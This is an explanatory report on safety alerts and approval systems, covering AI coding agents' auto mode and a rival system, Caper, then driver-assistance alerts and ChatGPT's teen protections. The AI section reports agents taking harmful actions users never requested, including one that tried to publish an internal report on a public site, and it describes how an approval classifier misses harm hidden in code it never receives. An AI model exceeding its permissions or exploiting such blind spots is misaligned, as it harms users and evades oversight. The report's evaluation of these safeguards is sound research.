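Administrators at business customers can choose everyone's starting mode or turn auto mode off altogether, according to Anthropic's documentation. Manual mode is still the default for organisations that use the company's configuration for HIPAA, the American health privacy law, and for automated runs. In those runs, any action that needs approval fails unless the organisation has arranged approval in advance.

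### Evidence from real sessions

Anthropic also compared real sessions from May and June 2026, when auto mode was still optional. It used only sessions that its safety systems had flagged for review, from accounts that had agreed to share their data. A model graded each session on how severe any harm was and how explicitly the user had asked for the action.

Anthropic counted harm as production-level if it scored at least 7 out of 10, roughly the severity of deleting rows from a live database. Among flagged sessions, 6.3% of those with manual approval contained production-level harm from an action the user hadn't explicitly requested, compared with 2.4% of those in auto mode. The share was higher with manual approval at every level of severity Anthropic tested.

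Users chose the mode themselves, so this was not a randomised test. Anthropic recommends that people personally review high-stakes changes to live systems. If they follow that advice, manual sessions will contain more opportunities for serious harm, however well people review them. The comparison could also be biased against auto mode, because people can leave it working for hours, and a longer session has more chances to go wrong.

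Another problem is that both percentages are shares of flagged sessions, not of all sessions. Suppose each mode had 10,000 sessions, including 10 with serious harm, and the safety systems flagged every harmful session. If they flagged 159 manual sessions and 417 auto mode sessions in total, the shares would be 6.3% and 2.4%, even though the two modes were equally safe. We have no particular reason to think flagging differed this much, but we would need the number of flagged and unflagged sessions in each mode to rule it out.

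The comparison has one advantage over the experiment with paid testers, since these users were doing their own work and had something to lose. The gap is in the same direction in both, but its size in the comparison may depend heavily on which users chose which mode. Outside firms that Anthropic commissioned to attack auto mode also found that it stopped most or all of their attempts, depending on the test.

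### A much less favourable benchmark

In October 2026, Wu and colleagues at Singapore Management University published a comparison of approval systems in which auto mode did far worse. The researchers are independent of Anthropic, but they were testing their own rival system, Caper.

The first of two task sets, SABER, consists of 682 ordinary development requests that can lead to a specific harm, such as leaking a password or deleting data, if the agent carries them out naively. In the 102 dangerous tasks of the second set, YoloFS-Ext, the user asks the agent to run a particular tool, which does the job but also deletes or overwrites an unrelated file. Each dangerous task has a harmless version with the same request and command, in which only the tool's code differs.

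| Approval system | SABER tasks ending in harm | Hidden-harm tasks ending in harm | Harmless twins wrongly blocked |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 19.7% | 71.6% | – |
| Auto mode | 14.8% | 62.7% | 3.9% |
| Caper, inside Claude Code | 10.0% | 6.9% | 2.0% |
| Caper, in the researchers' own software | 6.7% | 7.8% | 1.0% |

The harm figures are shares of all SABER tasks, and in most of those tasks the agent did no harm even when nothing was checking it. Auto mode's 14.8% is therefore not the share of dangers it missed. The harm rate was 4.9 percentage points lower with auto mode than with no approval, a reduction of about a quarter. This difference is uncertain, because the 95% intervals for the two figures overlap and the agent without approval ran in different software. The comparison between auto mode and Caper inside Claude Code is cleaner, because only the approver changed.

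Auto mode blocked the harmful command in 3.9% of the dangerous tasks and the corresponding harmless command in 3.9% of their twins. It couldn't distinguish the two because the difference was in code that the classifier hadn't received.

The benchmark is compatible with the 89% from the paid-tester experiment because auto mode's catch rate depends on the kind of danger. In the experiment, the command itself was clearly dangerous, and auto mode usually stopped it. In the hidden-harm tasks, the command looked harmless and was exactly what the user had requested, so auto mode almost always let it run. Neither test shows how common each kind of danger is in everyday work.

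The benchmark also gives little reason to return to manual prompts. Wu and colleagues tested no human reviewers, but a person would see the same command for the dangerous tool and its harmless counterpart. They could tell the two apart only by reading the tool's code, which isn't possible when the tool is compiled and its source code isn't available.

Auto mode might have scored better with the models Anthropic normally uses. The researchers ran each task once, with GLM-5.3-Flash as the agent and OpenAI's gpt-5.6-luna as the classifier. They also corrected SABER's scoring rules, although auto mode's result was similar under the original rules, at 16.0% compared with 22.9% with no approval. A better classifier might judge more accurately what the user had agreed to, but it still couldn't assess code it didn't receive.

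### Checking what a command does

Caper addresses that gap by running a command before deciding whether to allow it. It saves a snapshot of an isolated workspace, runs the command there and records which files changed, which secrets the command read and what it tried to send elsewhere. An AI model then compares a short report of these effects with the user's request. If the model approves, Caper keeps the result. Otherwise, it restores the snapshot and tells the agent why.

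The evidence available to the AI model mattered more than how strict it was. Without the report, the model allowed harm in 17.6% of the tasks with hidden harm and blocked 61.8% of the matching harmless tasks. With the report, the same model allowed harm in 7.8% and wrongly blocked 1.0%. A typical decision took just over three seconds with or without the report.

Restoring a snapshot can't undo a sent email or a leaked password, so Wu and colleagues cut off network access during the trial run. This makes it harder to check commands that depend on an outside service. A program might also behave differently in the trial workspace, or do its damage later.

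The timing of the check also matters. The researchers tested a system that showed the agent what had changed after each command and relied on the agent to undo any damage. With this system, harm occurred in 35.3% of the hidden-harm tasks, about half the rate with no protection but more than four times the rate with Caper.

### Why asking more often can protect less

An automatic check can also select which actions a person should review. Turan (2026), in *Oversight Has a Capacity*, argues that asking the user to review every action can make them less safe. Each extra prompt gives the user another chance to catch a danger, but it also uses up attention that the user may need for a later one.

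In Turan's model, a reviewer catches every danger until they have answered a certain number of prompts. Each further prompt lowers their chance of catching a danger by two percentage points, to a minimum of 20%. Suppose a reviewer starts to tire after 25 prompts, and an agent takes 200 actions in a day, 10 of them dangerous. A filter picks out the riskiest actions for review and lets the rest run. The last three columns below are based on an invented but reasonably good filter and on dangerous actions being spread evenly through the prompts.

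| Prompts shown | Dangerous actions among them | Average chance of catching one | Dangerous actions stopped |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 4 | 100% | 4.0 |
| 40 | 8 | 94% | 7.5 |
| 200 | 10 | 38% | 3.8 |

Showing the reviewer 40 prompts stops about twice as many dangerous actions as showing 10 or 200. With 10 prompts, six dangerous actions run without anyone seeing them, while with 200 the reviewer sees every dangerous action but is too tired to catch most of them.

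Showing the reviewer fewer prompts helps only if the filter is good at selecting dangerous actions. Forty prompts picked at random would include two of the dangerous actions on average, and the reviewer would stop 1.9 of them, half as many as they would by reviewing everything. Turan's filter performed poorly on a set of 125 mostly difficult actions, so the best policy in the simulation still sent 64% to 72% of them to the reviewer. With a reviewer who began to tire after 25 prompts, 42% of dangerous actions got through under the best policy, compared with 57% when the filter sent everything.

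Turan assumed how quickly the reviewer would tire rather than measuring it in people. The experiment with paid testers supports the assumption that reviewers catch fewer dangers as they see more prompts, but not that they catch every danger at first. If the reviewer in the example instead caught 17% of dangers in the first 50 prompts and 5% after that, a reviewer shown 40 prompts would stop 1.4 dangerous actions, and one shown 200 would stop 0.8. Showing fewer prompts would still be better, but automatic blocking would have to provide most of the protection.

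Zhou, Roy and colleagues (2025) studied the same choice in terms of time in *When Should Users Check?*, a paper that appeared at the human-computer interaction conference CHI 2026. Small errors add up, so an agent that gets each step right 90% of the time will complete ten steps without a mistake only about 35% of the time. A user who checks only at the end may have to search the whole history for the first error, and the agent must then redo everything after it. Checking every step avoids this but takes a lot of time. Their model adds up the expected time for checking, finding errors and redoing work, and places the checkpoints where the total is lowest.

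In a test of these checkpoints, 48 people supervised a simulated agent as it filled a shopping basket, edited images and played a cooking game. Compared with a single check at the end, the checkpoints cut the average time by 13.5%, from 265 to 229 seconds, and 39 of the 48 preferred them. The benefit came mainly from catching early mistakes. When the error came late, the extra checks made the task take slightly longer.

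This result is compatible with Turan's. Zhou and colleagues showed that people do better with a few well-placed checks than with one at the end, and in Turan's model, it is better to have fewer checks than one per action.

However, a model that accounts for time but not harm would rarely prompt users to check a very reliable agent's actions, even if one of the agent's rare mistakes could wipe out a company's database. Zhou and colleagues acknowledge this and suggest that future systems could require a check before high-stakes actions, no matter how accurate the agent is.

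### Approving the plan instead of each command

Zhou and colleagues also suggest letting users review the agent's plan before it starts, because early errors often come from misunderstanding the goal. Claude Code offers this in plan mode, where the agent explores the project, writes a proposal, and normally can't edit source code until the user approves. The 39% rejection rate suggests that people think more about these proposals than about individual commands.

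Plans also leave the decision to the person best able to make it. Wang, Li and Tian (2026), in *Reframing LLM Agent Security as an Agent–Human Interaction Problem*, argue that people must stay involved in security decisions because requests are often too vague for even a perfect model to work out what the user would accept. When they surveyed 21 agent products in April 2026, 15 asked for approval while the agent worked, and they found none that relied on a model to check actions against the user's intent. Auto mode now does much of this checking by default, but its most common known mistake is inferring consent that the user never gave, which is the kind of mistake their argument predicts.

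Approving a plan can't replace checks on individual actions, because the agent may run into something the plan didn't cover. Anthropic describes a case among its own staff in which an agent failed to upload a report to an internal drive and tried to publish it on a public code-sharing site instead. Someone who had approved a plan to upload the report would have had no reason to expect this. Auto mode blocked the attempt and asked the user what to do.

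Claude Code can combine the two safeguards, since a user who approves a plan can choose to continue in auto mode. But if the user started the session with bypass mode enabled, this choice switches the session to bypass mode instead, according to Anthropic's documentation. Even a user who has read the plan carefully then has very little protection if the agent departs from it.

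## Driver assistance: why some alerts are turned off and others are kept

Drivers were switching off safety alerts long before anyone used a coding agent, and researchers have checked the settings in thousands of cars. Most of the evidence concerns four systems:

- Lane departure warning alerts the driver when the car drifts out of its lane and the turn signal is off.
- Lane-keeping assistance, also called lane departure prevention, gently steers or brakes the car back into its lane.
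- Automatic emergency braking applies the brakes when a collision is imminent, usually after a forward collision warning has alerted the driver.
- Intelligent speed assistance reads the speed limit from road signs, a digital map or both, and warns the driver or slows the car when it goes too fast.

Driver assistance systems don't wait for an answer the way a permission prompt does. But a driver who ignores a beep may hear it again at the next bend, so the temptation to turn it off permanently is similar.

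### Inspections at dealerships

In 2015, 2016 and 2023, researchers from the Insurance Institute for Highway Safety (IIHS), an American research organisation funded by car insurers, inspected cars that customers had brought to dealerships for service and recorded which systems were on. *Lane maintenance systems still a turnoff for many drivers* (IIHS, 2017) describes the first two rounds of inspections, and *Drivers’ use of front crash prevention, lane departure warning and prevention* (Cox, Reagan and Cicchino, 2024) reports the third.

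| Year of inspection | Cars | Lane systems on | Forward collision systems on |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2015 | 265, all Hondas | 32.8% | All but one car |
| 2016 | 983, from nine manufacturers | 51% | 93% |
| 2023 | 2,384, from six manufacturers | 87% | 96% (of 293 cars) |

The Honda result is especially clear because every car had both kinds of warning. Lane departure warning was off in about two-thirds of the cars and forward collision warning in only one car, so the owners can't have disliked warnings in general.

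Drivers turn off lane departure warnings more often than forward collision warnings, most likely because lane warnings go off more often when nothing is wrong. Many drivers change lanes without signalling, and the system registers each of these changes as a drift. Forward collision warnings are much rarer in normal driving, and when one sounds, there is usually something close ahead.

A lane warning during a deliberate lane change is technically correct, because the car did cross the line. A false alarm would be a warning about a line that isn't there. But the driver's experience is much the same in both cases, because the alarm sounds when there is no danger. Permission prompts can also work as designed and still interrupt users when there is no danger.

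Drivers' use of lane systems rose, but probably by less than the change from 51% to 87% suggests. Mazdas and Volvos each made up about a third of the cars in 2023, partly because the researchers spent twice as long at those dealerships, and owners of both makes nearly always leave their lane systems on. A fairer comparison uses only the four manufacturers that took part in both 2016 and 2023. Among their cars with lane-keeping assistance, use rose for Ford, Honda and Volvo and stayed near 100% for Mazda, although the 2016 study included only two such Mazdas.

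### What changed in the cars

One change was the spread of lane-keeping assistance, which corrects the drift itself. In 2016, 44% of the cars had it, and those cars were 35% more likely to have their lane system on than cars that could only warn. By 2023, 99% had it. Unlike a warning, a correction does some of the work for the driver. Quality also seems to matter. Cox and colleagues cite earlier IIHS research in which drivers more often kept the systems that steered sooner and prevented more drifts.

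Many manufacturers also replaced sound with vibration in the seat or steering wheel. In 2016, 54% of warning systems that used vibration were turned on, compared with 46% of those that used sound. By 2023, four of the six manufacturers mainly used vibration or let the driver choose it, according to IIHS's *Fewer drivers are opting out of lane departure prevention* (2024). The other two, Hyundai and Kia, still relied mainly on sound and had the highest share of systems switched off. In a separate field study that Cox and colleagues describe, drivers who could choose preferred a vibrating seat to a beep by nine to one. A beep sounds urgent, which irritates drivers when they know nothing urgent is happening.

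Manufacturers also made the systems harder to turn off. In 2016, drivers could turn off most lane systems by pressing a button, but owners of the Volvo XC90 had to go through several steps in a menu. Its lane system was on in 86% of cases, far above the average. By 2023, slightly over half of the cars used a menu. After adjusting for the manufacturer, the type of system and the driver's age and gender, the researchers found that lane systems in these cars were 15% more likely to be on than those in the other cars.

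Mazda's cars suggest that a menu makes little difference when drivers are content with the system. The lane system was off in none of the 254 Mazdas that controlled it through a menu and in 1% of the 452 that used a button. The Mazdas with a menu also had a button that turned off several systems for the current trip. The researchers recorded only the menu setting, so a driver who pressed that button on every trip would still have counted as a user. Excluding these cars lowers overall use from 87% to 85%.

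The evidence that fewer false alarms helped is more indirect, because none of the three IIHS studies counted alarms. Cox and colleagues cite a simulator experiment in which drivers found a lane warning more pleasant when it gave fewer false alerts. In another study, drivers who thought a system detected lane lines consistently were more likely to say they would leave it on. In the 2023 inspections, a car's lane system was 2% less likely to be on for every additional 10,000 miles the car had travelled, which is weak evidence that irritation builds up with use.

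Manufacturers made these changes over the same years, often in the same cars, so the inspections can't show how much each one contributed. This matters for anyone copying the approach, because vibration and better steering make a safeguard less annoying, while putting the off switch in a menu keeps the safeguard on even for drivers who are just as annoyed as before.

### Speed warnings that drivers see or hear

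The 2023 inspections also covered speed warnings, which were still optional equipment in the United States. Of 1,214 cars with a speed warning system, 70% had at least the visual warning on, usually a speed-limit icon that flashes or turns red. Of the 763 that could also sound an alert, only 14% had the sound on.

Among the Mazdas inspected, 77% displayed the speed limit, 22% had the visual warning on and 2% had the audible one on. The 2% doesn't necessarily mean that drivers tried the sound and disliked it, because many may never have heard it. The owner's manual for one 2017 Mazda says that the car leaves the factory showing the speed limit but with the warnings off. If other Mazdas have the same default, their owners had to turn the warnings on themselves. Hondas have no audible alert, but the visual warning is on by default in three of the five Honda versions in the study, and many more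 Honda owners than Mazda owners had it on.

The 14% is therefore partly a take-up rate for an opt-in safeguard, like the 8% to 10% of Sky's new customers who chose a web filter when asked. In an IIHS survey of drivers who had never used the technology, about 60% said they would find speeding alerts acceptable. This doesn't contradict the inspections, although some of those drivers would no doubt change their minds after a week of alerts.

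The quieter warning may also do less good, even if more drivers leave it on. Drivers can easily miss an icon, while audible alerts do reduce speeding, and Cox and colleagues cite an estimate that widespread use of audible alerts would cut fatal crashes by about 5%. Suppose, for illustration, that drivers slowed down for one in ten visual warnings and nine in ten audible ones. If visual warnings were on in 70% of cars and audible ones in 14%, the visual warnings would slow drivers down on 7% of occasions and the audible ones on about 13%.

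Manufacturers could make the alert more tolerable by having it sound only when drivers exceed the limit by a larger margin. In an IIHS survey, 80% of drivers said they would accept an audible alert at 10 mph over the limit, but only 30% would accept one at 1 or 2 mph over. In a US government test, an alert set at 8 mph over the limit still cut the time that drivers spent more than 20 mph over it. On a street with a 25 mph limit, however, a fixed margin of 10 mph lets a driver reach 35 mph, a speed at which a pedestrian who is hit is much more likely to die. Cox and colleagues therefore suggest setting the margin as a percentage of the limit. With a margin of 11%, the alert would sound at about 28 mph on that street and at about 8 mph over the limit on many interstate highways.

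### What an inspection can't show

All the systems in the 2023 study kept their last setting when the driver restarted the car. The researchers had to leave out any system that turns itself back on, because an inspector would find it on even if the owner always drove with it off.

This exclusion removed few of the lane systems, most of which still kept their settings, but it removed most of the emergency braking systems. The manufacturers in the study had largely made emergency braking impossible to turn off or made it switch back on at each start, although no American law yet required either. Emergency braking was on in 93% of the 293 cars that remained. It was off in 14% of the Ford F-150s, pickup trucks on which owners may mount a snowplough in front of the sensors. Emergency braking is probably on in more than 93% of all new cars.

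The settings of cars in a service bay may not match those of cars that are about to crash. Cox and colleagues cite a study that used the electronic records of crashed Hondas. Just before the crash, about twice as many had forward collision systems on as had lane systems on, and both percentages were close to those from the 2016 inspections. The match is encouraging but may be partly luck, since the crash study covered only Hondas and the inspections covered nine manufacturers.

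### What drivers say about themselves

Surveys give a gloomier picture than the IIHS inspections. The following table shows the share of respondents who said they turned off each system.

| Survey | Lane keeping | Speed assistance | Emergency braking |
|---|---|---|---|
| More than 500 German truck drivers, reported in 2026 | 56% | 16% | 5% |
| 1,561 British car owners, 2025 | 42% | 46% | 34% |

The German figures come from ETSC's *HGV safety systems frequently deactivated by drivers, according to German survey* (2026), which summarises work by the German Road Safety Council. The British ones come from the consumer organisation Which?'s *Car safety tech driving motorists round the bend*.

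MdynamiX's *Assessment of Advanced Driver Assistance and Dynamic Control Assistance Systems (ADAS/DCAS)* (2025), commissioned by the motoring federation FIA, includes a larger European survey. Of 13,374 respondents, 30.7% said they actively switched off lane keeping, but only 12.8% said the same of adaptive cruise control, which holds a set distance from the car in front. More than four-fifths of the responses came from Germany and Austria, so the averages mostly reflect those two countries. Danish drivers were happier with both systems, but almost 95% of the Danish respondents were men, and men tended to give higher scores throughout the survey.

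Smy reports in *Australian drivers are turning off “annoying” safety systems, study shows* that almost one in five Australian drivers told the insurer AAMI they had turned off some driver assistance. Lane systems were again turned off most often, and 69% of those who had turned something off called the systems annoying or distracting. Smy also compares Australia's 16% for turning off emergency braking with Britain's 34%. But the 16% is almost certainly a share of the drivers who had turned something off, because they made up fewer than 20% of all drivers. That would put the figure for all Australian drivers at around 3%.

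Surveys and inspections measure different things, which explains much of the gap between their results. The Which? survey counted anyone who turned a system off at least some of the time. A driver who turned off lane keeping only on narrow country roads, for one trip in ten, would be included in the 42%, but an inspector who checked the car after each trip would find the system on nine times in ten. If all the drivers in the 42% did this, lane keeping would still be on for about 96% of trips.

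The cars differ as well. Many European systems turn themselves back on at each start, so a driver who dislikes one has to keep switching it off and is likely to remember that. An American who turned off a lane warning three years ago may have forgotten that it exists. Respondents can also confuse one system with another, and people with a grievance may be more willing to answer a survey about driver assistance. The inspections are a better guide to how much of the time a system is on, provided that it keeps its last setting, while the surveys are more useful for finding out why drivers object.

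Their objections complicate the American finding that steering correction made lane systems more popular. In the European survey, the most common reason for switching off lane keeping was that it intervened unpleasantly (54.4%), followed by unreliability (32.8%) and unpleasant warnings (27.9%). Drivers were noticeably less satisfied with it on country roads than on motorways. A small steering correction is welcome on a wide road with clear markings, but it can be alarming on a narrow road where the driver has to cross the centre line to pass a parked car. The American inspections took place around one large city, where drivers may meet fewer such narrow roads.

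ETSC attributes much of the problem to poor training, since 32% of the truck drivers had received no introduction to the systems and another 45% had relied on informal advice from colleagues. MdynamiX found that drivers who felt very familiar with lane keeping rated it 3.49 out of 5, while those who didn't rated it 1.80. But drivers who dislike a system early on may turn it off and never become familiar with it, so better training might help less than this gap suggests. Training also wouldn't stop the alarms, and 53% of the truck drivers found the frequent warnings, errors and interventions distracting or annoying.

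### How switching off hides a system's value

A safeguard that works well can still look weak in accident statistics if many drivers turn it off. IIHS's *Lane departure warning, blind spot detection help drivers avoid trouble* (2017) describes a study by Jessica Cicchino that compared police-reported crashes from 2009 to 2015 in cars with and without lane departure warning. After adjusting for the driver's age, gender and insurance risk, among other things, Cicchino found that cars with the system had 11% fewer crashes of the kinds it is meant to prevent, and 21% fewer such crashes with injuries. Earlier analyses of insurance claims had shown no benefit.

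Earlier research had found much larger effects. The relevant crashes fell by nearly half in American truck fleets, and relevant injury crashes fell by 53% among Volvos in Sweden. Cicchino estimated that the new results would have matched these if drivers had always kept the system on.

We can check this roughly by dividing the overall reduction by coverage, which gives the reduction while the system is on. If lane departure warning was on for 51% of the dangerous events, as in the 2016 inspections, a 21% fall in injury crashes implies a fall of about 41% with the system on. If it was on for 32.8%, the Honda rate, the implied fall is 64%. The Swedish figure lies between these two estimates.

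For crashes of all severities, the same calculation raises 11% to 22% or 34%, still well short of the result for trucks. Differences between professional and ordinary drivers may explain some of the remaining gap. The calculation assumes that people who turn the system off face the same dangers as those who leave it on. Nobody knows how often the system was on in the earlier studies.

Full use wouldn't prevent every crash either, because a warning may not help a driver who can't respond. IIHS examined 631 crashes in which a car had drifted out of its lane and found that 34% of the drivers were physically incapacitated, for example because they had fallen asleep or become ill.

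Coverage also helps to identify implausibly large results. A simpler analysis, which ignored differences between drivers, estimated an 86% fall in fatal crashes. But a system that is off in about half of all cars can't prevent 86% of fatal crashes unless nearly all of them would have happened in the cars where it is on. There were few fatal crashes, so chance and differences between drivers probably account for much of the estimated fall.

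Even the modest adjusted figures mean a lot of harm prevented. Cicchino calculated that fitting lane departure warning to every passenger vehicle would have prevented nearly 85,000 police-reported crashes in 2015, assuming drivers used it at the rates of the time.

### Systems that come back at every start

The European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2019/2144* (2019) lets drivers turn off some safety systems, but only until the next time the car is started. It requires new cars to have intelligent speed assistance, which drivers can turn off. They can also turn off emergency braking and emergency lane keeping, but only one at a time and through a sequence of steps. The audible warnings are easier to silence, and silencing them leaves the braking and steering on.

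If the system resets to on at the start of every trip, a driver who doesn't want it has to turn it off each time. Leaving it on is easier, unless the alerts are more annoying than pressing the button. The reset also protects the next person to drive the car, who may not know that anyone changed the settings. The risk is that drivers turn the system off out of habit and stop considering whether they need it for a particular trip.

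To find out how drivers respond, the European Union (2023) required manufacturers to report the average time between speed assistance coming on and the driver switching it off. From July 2024, national authorities had to send the combined figures to the European Commission at least every six months for two years. An average of a few seconds would suggest drivers switch the system off by habit before they start driving, while a longer average would suggest they are reacting to something on the road.

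The United States has adopted a stricter rule for emergency braking, although it doesn't apply yet. The Code of Federal Regulations' *Standard No. 127; Automatic emergency braking systems for light vehicles* bars manufacturers from providing an off switch, except in police vehicles. Automatic braking may also turn off as a side effect of another setting the driver selects, such as a towing mode or a low gear range for off-road driving. It must be back on at the next start, unless the driver left the car in that low range.

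Volkswagen and the Alliance for Automotive Innovation, the industry's trade group, asked the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA) to allow a manual switch to turn off automatic braking. They said the braking could be unhelpful or dangerous, for example, on racetracks, in parades where cars move slowly among pedestrians, or when a kayak on the roof overhangs the sensors. NHTSA refused in *Federal Motor Vehicle Safety Standards; Automatic Emergency Braking Systems for Light Vehicles* (2024), saying that the exceptions it already allowed served safety best.

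The carmakers' examples are real but rare, so they are a better argument for a switch that resets than for one that stays off. With a European-style switch, a driver in a parade could turn off automatic braking for an hour and have it back for the journey home. The American rule avoids the risk that drivers will use such a switch on ordinary trips, but it leaves them no remedy if the system brakes for no reason. The rule therefore depends heavily on the system's accuracy, and the standard includes tests for false braking. In one test, the car must cross a steel plate in the road without braking sharply.

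The standard is due to apply to most new vehicles built from September 2029. The Alliance challenged it in court in January 2025, but the case has been on hold since that February, according to Harris, Cheatum and Brown (2026) in *The Road Ahead for FMVSS 127*. On 24 November 2026, NHTSA proposed delaying the standard until September 2031. Its *Trump’s Transportation Department Extends Automatic Emergency Braking Mandate by Two Years* explains that current systems still struggle to avoid collisions at high speed and in poor light. NHTSA is also asking for data on false braking. Despite the headline, the delay is only a proposal, and the 2029 deadline stands until the agency adopts a final rule. The campaign group Advocates for Highway and Auto Safety called the delay unnecessary and dangerous in a statement quoted by Perez (2026) in *Feds Want to Delay Critical Automatic Emergency Braking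 Tech in New Cars*.

### When a mandatory alert is wrong

Drivers may not trust an alert even if the law requires the car to give it at every start. In June 2026, Thatcham Research, a British organisation that assesses vehicles for insurers, published road tests of speed assistance in three cars. *Real-world testing reveals weaknesses in intelligent speed assist approval framework* (Awan, 2026) gives the results for the best and the worst.

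| Car | Share of distance with the correct limit | Share of limit changes the car got right |
|---|---|---|
| Best | 98.4% | 90.3% |
| Worst | 91.3% | 74.3% |

EU approval tests measure accuracy over distance, which makes the systems look better than they are. A car can display the right limit for miles on a motorway and then get it wrong at the exit. Drivers notice these mistakes because they check the limit and adjust their speed when it changes. On a trip with 20 limit changes, the worst car would get about five wrong and the best about two. All three cars also displayed limits that don't exist in Britain, such as 5 mph and 100 mph. If the speed assistance also operates the cruise control, a mistake like this can make the car brake or accelerate sharply.

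Thatcham argues that such errors lead drivers to lose confidence in the system and switch it off. Its road tests measured the errors but not how often drivers switched the system off, so the link is an inference, though a reasonable one. A survey by Which? only partly supports it. Britain had not yet adopted the EU's rules when Which? published the survey, but most cars sold there use software designed for both markets. The survey found that 46% of users turned off speed assistance at least some of the time, and most of them said they didn't need it. Some may have meant that the system was often wrong, but others may not want a car to supervise their speed, in which case greater accuracy would win back only some of these drivers.

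When the European Commission consulted on the detailed rules, respondents said that audible warnings were annoying and that the accuracy targets would be hard to meet. The final rules let manufacturers choose between sound, vibration, resistance in the accelerator pedal and automatic speed control. The sound or vibration comes only after a visual warning, so a driver who slows down promptly never hears or feels it.

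Safety ratings can push manufacturers beyond the legal minimum. Euro NCAP, which rates new cars in Europe, used to award points for some systems just for being fitted, and tested others on a track. According to Which?, Euro NCAP planned to add real-world driving to its tests from January 2026 and to consider how driver-friendly the systems are, so an intrusive system can now lower a car's score. MdynamiX notes that Euro NCAP's separate tests of assisted driving already marked cars down for abrupt or late steering corrections.

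Manufacturers will still have to balance safety against annoyance. Yousif Al-Ani, an engineer at Thatcham, told Which? that a car set to intervene sooner is easier to insure "but also more annoying to drive" (quoted by Smy). The best setting depends on how many drivers would turn the system off because it annoys them. For example, if a system prevents 50% of the relevant crashes when it is on and 90% of drivers keep it on, it prevents 45% of them overall, compared with 42% for a system that prevents 60% but that only 70% of drivers keep on.

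## Teenagers and chatbots: parental controls and teen modes

When a teenager uses a chatbot, a parent or the company usually controls the safeguards, whereas drivers decide for themselves whether to keep a lane warning on. The teenager may also be the one who most wants the safeguards off. Some companies offer controls that parents have to find and turn on. Others automatically turn on protections for every account they believe belongs to a teenager. OpenAI introduced parental controls for ChatGPT in September 2025 and has since added automatic protections.

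### Controls that parents have to turn on

Social media companies offered parental controls years earlier, and few families used them. Snapchat's version, Family Center, requires a parent and a teenager to link their accounts. NBC News reported that Evan Spiegel, who runs the company behind Snapchat, told a US Senate committee in January 2024 that about 20 million American teenagers used the app and about 400,000 of them (2%) had linked their accounts to a parent's.

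Instagram did little better, with fewer than 10% of its teenage users having parental supervision at the end of 2022, according to a Washington Post report quoted by Social Media Today. Of the parents who did use it, fewer than 10% had changed any of their child's settings, so fewer than one teenager in 100 had a parent who had changed one. The figures came from unnamed people familiar with the matter, but they fit what Spiegel said about Snapchat. The Washington Post's *Meta says its parental controls protect kids. But hardly anyone uses them* also reported that child-safety experts inside Meta, Instagram's owner, had warned against relying on tools that so few families used.

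Parents report much higher use of parental controls in surveys. *Parents are worried about their kids' smartphone use* (Greenfield, 2025) describes a Family Online Safety Institute survey of 1,000 parents and 1,000 children aged 10 to 17. About half of the parents used controls on tablets, 47% on smartphones and 35% on game consoles. TikTok paid for part of the survey, though the institute, a nonprofit, says the company did not influence it.

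The survey covered controls on the device, while the Snapchat and Instagram figures count links inside a single app. A parent might set a time limit on a phone once and never open the controls of the dozen apps installed on it. Some parents also have less control than their answers suggest. Stephen Balkam, who runs the institute, told Greenfield that in an earlier survey many parents admitted asking their children to help set up the controls.

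Parents whose children spent less time on screens were more likely to use controls. The controls may have reduced screen time, or watchful parents may be more likely both to limit screen time and to use controls. If the second explanation is right, controls are most often missing in the homes where children spend the most time online, so the share of children's online time they cover is lower than the share of families that use them.

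### ChatGPT's controls of September 2025

OpenAI's *Introducing parental controls* (2025) describes a similar system of linked accounts. Either the parent or the teenager can send an invitation, and the controls start only after the other accepts it. The controls therefore require the agreement of the teenager whose use they will restrict.

Linking a parent's ChatGPT account to a teenager's automatically turned on extra protection against graphic content, dangerous viral challenges, extreme beauty ideals, and sexual, romantic or violent roleplay. Only parents could turn this protection off. They could also block ChatGPT at certain hours, remove voice conversations or image generation, and receive an alert if OpenAI's staff saw signs that the teenager was in acute distress.

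OpenAI does not appear to have published the share of teenage accounts linked to a parent. Experience at Snapchat and Instagram suggests that it is low, although parents may worry more about a chatbot than about a photo-sharing app. The share limits how many teenagers the alerts can cover, because OpenAI can send them only to a linked parent.

### Protections that start on

OpenAI presented the 2025 controls as a stopgap until it could identify teenagers itself. In January 2026, it announced that it would use a machine-learning model to estimate whether a user was under 18. The estimate is based on the age the user gave, how long the account has existed, when and how the person uses it, and the general topics they discuss. OpenAI applies the teenage protections to accounts that the model predicts belong to someone under 18, even if the user entered an adult's date of birth.

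ChatGPT for Teens, which OpenAI launched on 18 August 2026, expanded those protections. It is a set of settings, instructions and filters that ChatGPT applies to accounts of users aged 13 to 17, not a separate app or AI model. OpenAI's *Introducing ChatGPT for Teens* (2026) lists reminders to take breaks, prompts to work through homework instead of copying an answer, and stricter rules on topics such as self-harm and eating disorders. ChatGPT is also supposed to avoid romantic language and never imply that it has feelings. MacRumors' *OpenAI Announces ChatGPT for Teens With Built-In Safeguards and Learning Prompts* (2026) reports that the launch covered free and paid personal accounts worldwide, with Australia following in September.

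These protections start without any action by a parent. This removes the main weakness of the social media controls, but it makes the protections depend on whether OpenAI gets the user's age right.

Instagram made a similar change in September 2024, when it began placing teenagers in accounts with stricter settings. In April 2025, Meta reported that 97% of users aged 13 to 15 had kept the default protections. Only about 60% of Sky's new customers kept a web filter that was already on, but they were adults who could remove it themselves, while Instagram users under 16 need a parent's permission to loosen their settings. The 97% therefore reflects the permission requirement as well as the default. It also excludes users in this age group whom Instagram believes to be adults.

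### Who can change what

Parents can switch some of ChatGPT's protections on or off, but teenagers cannot change them. The table shows the main settings on a linked account, according to OpenAI's *Managing parental controls in ChatGPT*.

| Setting | Default | Who can change it |
|---|---|---|
| Reduced sensitive content | On | Parent |
| Safety alerts to the parent | On | Parent |
| Quiet hours, when the teenager can't use ChatGPT | Off | Parent |
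| Study hours, when new chats start in a tutoring mode | Off | Parent |
| Voice conversations and image generation | On | Parent |
| Use of the teenager's conversations to improve OpenAI's models | On | Parent |

Several of these defaults leave the teenager with fewer restrictions. A parent who links the accounts and changes nothing gets the content protection and the alerts, but no quiet hours and no limit on voice or images. If parents on ChatGPT behave like those on Instagram, most will leave the defaults unchanged.

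Parents can't remove every protection either. According to OpenAI's *Reduce sensitive content in ChatGPT*, turning off the sensitive-content setting removes one extra safeguard but doesn't turn a teenager's account into an adult one. Teenagers without a linked parent can't turn the setting off, but they can set their own quiet hours and study hours.

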